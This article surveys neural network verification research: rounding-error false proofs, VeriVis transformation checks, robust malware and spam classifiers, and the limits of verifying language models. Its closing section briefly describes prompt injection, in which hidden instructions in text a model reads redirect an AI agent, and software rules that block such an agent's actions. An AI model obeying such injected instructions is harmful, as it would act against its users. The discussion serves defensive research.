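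Batch normalization was easier to handle than the sigmoid. After training, it only multiplies each value by a fixed number and adds another, so it creates no new cases. A sigmoid is curved, so splitting its range tightens the straight-line bounds but never makes them exact. A verifier can therefore keep splitting without reaching an answer if the true maximum lies exactly at the limit. Jana co-wrote a 2024 paper that extended branch and bound to such functions, and α,β-CROWN uses the method.

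Gaps remain for transformers. They normally use layer normalization, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input. The vision transformer benchmark replaces it with batch normalization and reduces the number of layers to two or three.

### The distance to language models

The competition's language benchmark shows how far these methods are from verifying a chatbot. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden neurons then sorts the sentences into two classes. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these cases, but the proofs cover only the classifier, so they can't rule out that the language model represents a sentence badly.

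Verifiers for large networks are usually sound but not complete, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes. Even then, results for language models cover only small parts of the models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports guaranteed bounds for a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The bounds concern attention, the step in which a model weighs the words of a text against one another, in the first two of the model's twelve layers. They don't establish anything about the text the model produces.

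Faster hardware alone won't close this gap, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would have to try them all in the worst case. A verifier with access to the weights might avoid this, but it would still need a compact description of the texts that matter. For images, "every pixel within 2 levels of this photograph" is such a description. It is much harder to find one for all the ways a user might phrase a dangerous request.

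### Rounding errors and bugs

A proof may be unreliable if the program that produced it makes rounding errors. Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. The ReluVal paper gives the example of a neuron whose output lies between 0.00000001 and 0.00000002. If the computer keeps only seven decimal places, both numbers become 0. When the next layer multiplies them by 1,000, the computer still gets 0 instead of a range from 0.00001 to 0.00002. Wang and colleagues found that Reluplex had reported false counterexamples for two ACAS Xu networks because of rounding.

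A false proof is more serious than a false counterexample, which does little harm because anyone can detect it by running the network on that input. There is no equally simple check for a proof. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for false proofs and found inputs that violated guarantees from a complete verifier.

ReluVal and Neurify guard against rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so rounding can only widen a range. This protects the verifier's calculation, but the network also runs in rounded arithmetic, and its output can differ slightly from one machine to another. An engineer could allow for that by proving a slightly stricter limit than the one required, as long as the margin is larger than any possible rounding error. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, accounts for floating-point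 errors when it runs on an ordinary processor, but its developers don't make the same claim for the faster GPU version.

The competition tightened its rules in 2026. A counterexample must now satisfy the input limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it themselves. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against another tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that under any rule of this kind, the verdict in the closest cases depends on the software that runs the network.

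Ordinary programming bugs may be a bigger problem than rounding. A false proof is hard to detect when nobody knows the right answer, so the α,β-CROWN team created SoundnessBench, a set of networks with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding. In 2026, the tool NeuralSAT received eight penalties on the benchmark's 60 cases, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty of the main track on the same benchmark. A penalty doesn't necessarily mean a false proof, because the report's count of wrong results also includes missing counterexamples. Eight of the thirteen tools in the main track gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect.

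Like any other test, a benchmark of this kind can't show that a verifier has no bugs. A stronger remedy would be for the verifier to produce a proof that a simpler, separate program can check. Researchers have begun to build such systems, and the organisers want to require proofs eventually, but they did not in 2026.

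## What can be specified, from lp-norm balls to real-world requirements

A complete specification of driving is out of reach, so in 2019 Pei and colleagues settled for testing or proving that a prediction still holds when the input changes in a stated way. The same kind of property applies outside driving. A speech recogniser should produce the same sentence when there is background noise, and a malware detector should still flag a program after its author has disguised the code. The usefulness of such a proof depends on which changes someone can state precisely.

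### The lp-norm ball

The most common way to state "a small change" is as a distance. An image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel, here from 0 for black to 1 for white. The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel, and the L-infinity ball of radius r around an image x is

B(x, r) = {x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ r for every pixel i}

Among the other lp distances, L0 is the number of pixels that differ, L1 is the sum of the absolute differences, and L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance.

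These balls suit verifiers well. An L-infinity ball gives each input a range from which the bound calculations start, and nobody has to know what the picture shows. If the radius is too small for a person to notice a difference, a change of label must be an error.

But the balls leave out some ordinary changes. If a black vertical line one pixel wide on a white image moves one pixel to the right, the pixels it leaves go from 0 to 1 and the pixels it enters go from 1 to 0, so the L-infinity distance is 1. The new image is outside every ball with a radius below 1. The ball of radius 1 includes it, but also includes every other possible image, so only a network that gives all images the same label could satisfy the property.

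Switching to another norm doesn't help. If the image is 28 pixels high, moving the line changes 56 pixels, while erasing it changes 28. The L1 distances are 56 and 28, and the L2 distances are about 7.5 and 5.3. Any ball large enough to contain the shifted line therefore also contains the blank image.

### How VeriVis checks every rotation

VeriVis, which Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) presented in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, lets the user choose a transformation, such as rotation, and a range for its parameter, such as −2 to 2 degrees. The network is locally safe for an image if its output stays acceptable for every parameter value in the range. It is globally safe if this holds for all images, but VeriVis doesn't attempt to prove global safety.

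The infinitely many angles between −2 and 2 degrees produce only finitely many different images, because a pixel can only sit at whole-number coordinates. In a 3-by-3 image centred at (0, 0), the pixel at (1, 0) stays there after rounding until the image has turned 30 degrees, when it moves to (1, 1). It moves again to (0, 1) at 60 degrees. The corner pixels move at about 24 and 66 degrees. These four angles divide a quarter turn into five intervals, each producing a single image, so testing one angle from each interval covers the whole quarter turn.

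For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, VeriVis needs to check at most 95,496 angles to cover rotations from −2 to 2 degrees. (The paper's introduction gives this number for images of 299 by 299 pixels, but the results list 225,552 for those.) Checking them all on VGG-19, a large photo classifier, took about 12 minutes per image on a laptop. The method also handles the shifted line easily, since moving an image by up to 10 pixels gives at most 400 cases. It can't replace the lp tools, though. If each pixel of a 28-by-28 image can rise one level, fall one level or stay the same, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, far too many to check one by one.

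Pei and colleagues checked twelve transformations on fifteen systems, including five commercial vision services, and found violations in all of them. For brightness, VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many violations as a gradient-based search. The brightness levels that caused errors followed no obvious pattern, so a tester who found a few levels safe would have learned little about the levels in between. Retraining one network on such violations reduced their number by up to 60.2%.

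The paper also reports that 31.7% of images passed on average. This figure equals the average of four results for one network, MobileNet, on 100,000 test images. The four transformations were reflection and three kinds of smoothing, each of which produces only three or four versions of an image, so the figure doesn't measure how many images would pass under every small rotation. It is still a poor result for MobileNet, which classified about 71% of the unaltered images correctly.

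Checking combined transformations takes much longer, because VeriVis has to try every pair of values. Combining rotation with the study's 200 brightness levels would give about 19 million images for a single photograph, which would take more than 30 hours to check at the speed the group measured for VGG-19. The proof also covers only the images that VeriVis can make, and its simulated changes differ from real ones. VeriVis rotates an image by moving existing pixels around, whereas a tilted camera would record new values at every pixel.

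### Malicious PDF files

The distances used for images make even less sense in security, where each input number stands for something different. In three papers with Yizheng Chen as first author, Jana looked for better properties.

The first concerns malicious PDF files. A PDF is a tree of objects, and the classifier receives 3,514 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a certain path exists in the tree. An attacker who pastes in pages from a harmless document can change up to 1,195 features, while rewriting the metadata changes at most four. Both changes are easy to make, but their distances in an lp norm are very different. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, therefore measure distance by counting how many of the main branches under the root differ, which gives both changes a distance of one.

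Their basic properties require a malicious file to remain classified as malicious after any insertion into or deletion from a single branch. Ordinary training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. To enforce the properties, the group added a second loss for the worst answer that any permitted change could cause, and used interval bounds to ensure that this loss was never an underestimate.

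The table gives the share of malicious test files for which Chen and colleagues could prove that no permitted change would hide them.

| Classifier | False alarms | Insertion, one branch | Deletion, one branch | Deletion, two branches | Insertion, all branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.07% | 0% | 90.25% | 49.82% | 0% |
| Trained on one-branch insertion and deletion | 0.56% | 91.86% | 99.68% | 85.28% | 0% |
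| Also trained on insertion in all branches | 1.89% | 99.00% | 99.03% | 58.58% | 88.99% |

The zeros reflect real failures, because an attack using only the permitted insertions evaded these classifiers every time. False alarms look rare throughout, but they increased enough to matter to a company that scans millions of attachments. They rose from about 2 to 15 of the 2,698 harmless test files when the group trained on the two basic properties, and to about 51 when it added the third.

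The group then tested the classifiers against attacks that were not limited to the stated changes. One attack repeatedly inserted, deleted and replaced objects at random, kept the versions that the classifier scored as least suspicious, and ran the files to confirm that they were still harmful. It eventually evaded the classifier with the two basic properties for every starting file, but it had to change up to 475 features, compared with 133 for the ordinary network.

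Another attack placed malicious code in a harmless PDF, which none of the properties covers because they all start from a malicious file. The classifier with two properties missed all 250 of these files, and the one with three caught 50.8%. An attack designed for the three-property classifier reduced its detection rate to 44% after three weeks. The properties therefore made evasion take more work, as the group had intended, but did not prevent it.

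### What a change costs the attacker

If the aim is to make evasion difficult or expensive, a specification could state how difficult or expensive each change is for the attacker. A spammer can register a new domain name more cheaply than rent a new server, and a feature may be easy to raise but hard to lower. An lp ball ignores both differences because it allows every feature to move equally far in either direction.

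In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) rate the cost to an attacker of increasing or decreasing each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. Changes that cost little are allowed a wide range, and those that cost more a narrow range or none. They apply this to decision trees, which sort examples by comparing features with thresholds. For each possible threshold, the training program finds the examples that an attacker could move across it within the allowed ranges and assigns each to the side where it does the most damage. It then picks the threshold that works best under these conditions.

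On a set of links posted on Twitter, the best of 19 versions raised the cost of evasion by a factor of 10.6, but accuracy fell from 99.38% to 96.54% and false alarms rose from 0.89% to 4.09%. The advantage over lp norms is clearer in a different version, which was more accurate than a model trained with an L-infinity ball (97.82% against 96.59%), had about half as many false alarms, and had a higher evasion cost under all four of the group's cost scales.

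However, the factor of 10.6 depends on the group's own cost scale, which counts a medium-cost change as four times as expensive as a negligible one and rules out high-cost changes. A spammer with a cheap source of servers would face different costs. The method also doesn't prove anything about new links. It trains for robustness, and Chen and colleagues then calculate the cheapest evasion for particular examples. Training against a less restricted attacker sometimes produced a model that was both less accurate and cheaper to evade.

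### Properties that hold for all inputs

The third paper returns to proof. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, state properties for every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in the data. For a classifier that gives each Twitter account a spam score, with 0 or more meaning spam, they require the following:

- All else being equal, following more people never lowers the score, and having more followers never raises it.
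- Changing one cheap feature, such as the number of tweets, moves the score by at most 8.
- If the classifier is at least 98% sure that an account is spam, changing any one cheap feature can't clear it.
- The eight cheap features form four groups, and a spammer has to change features from at least two groups to overturn a verdict of that confidence.
- If no feature changes by more than a tenth of its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies, the score moves by at most 5.

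The rule about followers is based on what they cost. Chen and colleagues studied 6,125 posts offering Twitter accounts for sale on an underground forum and found that prices rose with the number of followers. A spammer can still lower the score, but has to pay for the followers.

The classifier consists of if-then rules, each of which adds a number to the score when its conditions hold. The score depends only on which of the rules' thresholds an input crosses, so the infinitely many inputs fall into a finite number of cases, much as the rotated images did. A standard solver can then search all the cases for a violation. For example, a detector for websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency gave a lower score to a site running three background tasks than to the same site running one. The training program turned this counterexample into a constraint, adjusted the rules and called the solver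 again. The loop ends either with a proof that no violations remain or with a report that the constraints can't all be met, in which case it produces no classifier.

For spam accounts, a classifier with all five properties caught 81.6% of spammers, compared with 87.0% for a standard model. False alarms rose from 2.3% to 2.4%. The mining detector with four properties still caught every malicious site, but its false alarms rose from 0.3% to 3.2%. Training took a median of 29 hours on the spam accounts, compared with one minute for the standard model.

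A property can hold for all inputs and still be weak. With the sigmoid, which the paper suggests for turning scores into probabilities, 98% confidence corresponds to a score of about 3.9. A limit of 8 on the effect of one feature would still let that score fall to −4.1, which corresponds to less than 2% confidence. The separate rule for confident verdicts prevents this for single features, but it doesn't protect accounts the classifier is only 90% sure about. A classifier that calls every account harmless also satisfies all five properties. None of them defines a spammer, so the definition still comes from labelled data.

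### From tested inputs to new ones

In 2019, Pei and colleagues could only hope that guarantees for individual inputs would carry over to others. That is reasonable when new data resemble the old. The one-branch insertion property held for 91.86% of about 3,400 malicious PDFs, so by ordinary statistics the share among similar files should be within about one percentage point of that. Pei and colleagues suggested adapting verifiers next to reason about whole distributions of inputs.

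Problems arise when the data change, and in security, attackers change them deliberately. If a proof fails for 8% of malicious files, an attacker can look for such files and send only those. By 2021, Jana and his co-authors had given up that hope for security, writing that these shifts are very common and that local robustness can't guarantee protection after deployment.

Their experiments support this. As a comparison, they trained 13 neural networks, each on a local version of one property. An attack searching beyond the training data found violations of that property in 11 of them. This shows that training a network to satisfy a property around known examples rarely makes the property hold everywhere. The result doesn't measure how often real accounts would violate the property, because some of the inputs the attack found may never occur in practice.

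A property proved for all inputs still holds when the data changes, but the classifier's accuracy may fall. The group split its data at random, and the spam accounts came from a collection published in 2011, so the detection rate of 81.6% is no guide to how many spammers the classifier would catch in a later year. Other work suggests the drop can be large. In the PDF paper, classifiers built so that adding content can never make a file look safer reached 99% accuracy on a random split. Incer and colleagues had earlier built a malware detector on the same principle and tested it over time on more than 1.1 million programs, where it detected only 62% of the malware. The two studies used different kinds of malware, so the passage of time may explain only part of the gap.

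The specification can also go out of date. The rule that more followers never raise suspicion makes sense while followers are expensive. If their price collapsed, the proof would still be valid, but the rule would give spammers a cheap way to look honest.

### From summer to winter

Another limitation acknowledged in 2019 was that the properties were largely "syntactic", meaning that they describe operations on pixels, such as adding the same number to each. Pei and colleagues asked how a verifier could handle a change of season from summer to winter.

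A formula with one parameter can describe a change in brightness, but no such formula turns a summer photograph into a winter one. Snow covers lane markings, trees lose their leaves, the sun is lower, and one photograph has countless possible winter versions. Even the weather effects in the group's tools are crude. VeriVis simulates fog by blurring a fog image and laying it over the photograph, so the fog doesn't get thicker with distance as real fog does.

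The 2019 article mentions generative networks, which learn to produce realistic images, as a more advanced way to imitate weather. In principle, a verifier could treat such a network and the driving network as one large network and prove that the steering stays safe for every setting of the "winter" control. The proof would cover only the winter conditions that the generative network can produce. If that network had never learned to produce black ice, the proof would leave it out, and nobody could tell this from the result.

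Engineers could instead state what the whole car must do, such as keep a minimum distance from anything in its path, without defining winter or pedestrians. They could then work out which mistakes by the camera network would matter. This is closer to what people want from a car, but it requires a model of the road and everyone on it. If other drivers can do anything in the model, a crash is always possible and no car passes. If their behavior is limited, the proof depends on real drivers staying within those limits.

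Requirements are easier to specify for the aircraft system ACAS Xu than for a system that takes images, because its inputs are quantities such as distance, speed and angle. An engineer can write a requirement that applies "for any intruder speed between 0 and 500 mph." The same is true of an account's number of followers in spam detection. A single pixel has no such meaning, which is a large part of why global properties appeared in Jana's work on spam and not in the work on driving.

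### Language models and agents

Users can word the same request in many ways, so rules about what a language model does are more promising than rules about the texts it reads. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for instance to send emails or delete files, and each use passes through ordinary software. An engineer can write a precise rule there, such as forbidding an agent to send files outside the company after it has read an unknown web page. The software can enforce this rule whatever the model writes, much like the wrapper around a self-driving network that Jana and his co-authors discussed in 2017.

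Such a rule would limit the damage from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. It wouldn't ensure that the emails the agent is allowed to send are true or sensible. A rule strict enough to stop every harmful action would probably also stop many useful ones.

Columbia University's outline of Jana's spring 2026 course lists prompt injection among the attacks, but it doesn't show how well he expects any defence to work. Jana writes on his home page that his work is tied together by the search for compact descriptions of what a system can do, "small enough to reason about and precise enough to verify". The angles in VeriVis and the if-then rules for spam accounts are descriptions of this kind. An agent's list of permitted actions could be another, although it would describe the software around the model, not the model itself.
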